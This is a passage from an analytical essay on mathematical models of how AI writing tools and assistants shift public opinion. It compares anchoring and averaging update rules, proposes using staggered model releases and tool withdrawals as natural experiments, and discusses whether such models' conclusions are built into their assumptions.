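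LinkedIn discontinued its post-improvement tool in 2026, shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper. Their equations predict how opinions would change after such a withdrawal. With s = 0.3, m = 0.9, original opinions averaging 0.40 and a neutral point of 0.80, people's opinions settle at an average of 0.476 while the tool is in use, and their edited posts average 0.508. On the day the tool disappeared, posts would drop to 0.476, and the remaining 0.076 gap from the original opinions would then shrink by 30% at every step. If people were not anchored to their original opinions, neither drop would occur, because they would already hold the AI's position. Few people discuss abortion or gun control on LinkedIn, so it is a poor place to test this on those topics, but comparing posts before and after a withdrawal would work on other platforms.

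Staggered releases, in which a new model reaches some countries or groups of users earlier than others, can measure the feedback strength k. In Hardt's recursion, people express an average of g·S + k·y, where g·S is what the stable signal contributes and y is the model's output. If two countries have the same signal but different models, the signal cancels:

k = (difference in what people express) / (difference in model output)

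If the new model is at 0.6 and the old one at 0.4, and people express 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, then k is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A developer who compares successive models in a single country can mistake the effect of a change in rents for a response to the AI. Comparing two countries avoids this mistake as long as rents change equally in both.

Averaging and anchoring also make different predictions about what happens after the second country gets the same AI. Suppose that people in both countries start at 0.40 and only the first country has an AI, at 0.80, for ten steps. Averaging predicts a gap of 0.26 between the countries at that point, and anchoring predicts a gap of 0.04. Once the second country has the AI too, the gap shrinks by a tenth at each step under averaging and closes immediately under anchoring. A gap that persists after both countries have the same AI is evidence that people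 carry their shifted opinions forward.

Such comparisons fail if the company releases a model first in the country where opinions are already changing, or if posts from one country influence opinions in the other. Qiu and colleagues had no such comparison group for the GPT version switches they studied, because the website switched all users at once.

Large platforms can run randomised experiments, and Meta has done so with its feeds. In a 2023 study by Nyhan and colleagues, seeing less content from like-minded sources did not reduce extreme or polarised attitudes. Starnini and colleagues point out that the experiment covered only three months around the 2020 US election, when Meta had special measures against misinformation in place, and that changing some users' feeds also affects the people they interact with. A null result over three months is consistent with people staying anchored to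 their initial opinions, but also with people averaging in others' opinions with a small weight, in which case their opinions would look quite different after ten years.

### Are the conclusions put in by hand?

Tomašev and colleagues present their equations as a way to generate hypotheses and find the settings where risks are concentrated, with little computation, before anyone runs large simulations with language-model agents. They do not present the equations as a forecast. They also say that simulations should inform studies of how people actually adopt a technology but cannot replace them.

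The objection to models of this kind is that their assumptions determine their results. If the modelled assistant only remembers the past, it will hold people back, and if the modelled people have no anchors, they will end up wherever a fixed AI stands. Starnini and colleagues write that many opinion models aim at generative sufficiency, which means finding a small set of principles that is enough to produce a pattern such as polarisation. Finding one such set shows little when several others produce the same pattern. In the worked example, four sets of principles produce a shift of 0.04.

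The objection is stronger against some results, such as the DeepMind model's best influence weight of zero, than against others. The dependence of the lag on the ratio a/r is less obvious, and it gives experimenters a reason to measure how fast the assistant updates as well as how persuasive it is. The condition under which a network amplifies an editing bias, m·(1 − s) > s, is also less obvious, and it replaces a vague worry with a specific question about stubbornness.

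Simple models narrow the questions in these cases, but less reliably when a modeller varies parameters within a single rule. If people update by averaging and the AI stays fixed, every influence weight between 0.01 and 0.5 leads to a forecast of 0.80. A sweep over that range would make the forecast look robust, even though adding an anchor of 0.9 would change it to 0.44. Checking a second rule usually takes one more line of code.

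Simulating societies with language-model agents, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would still leave the predictions dependent on a rule of belief change. The agents follow their own hidden rule, which made them converge more than real discussion groups did. A modeller who wants to know whether people have anchors would learn more from observing the same few hundred participants over ten sessions.
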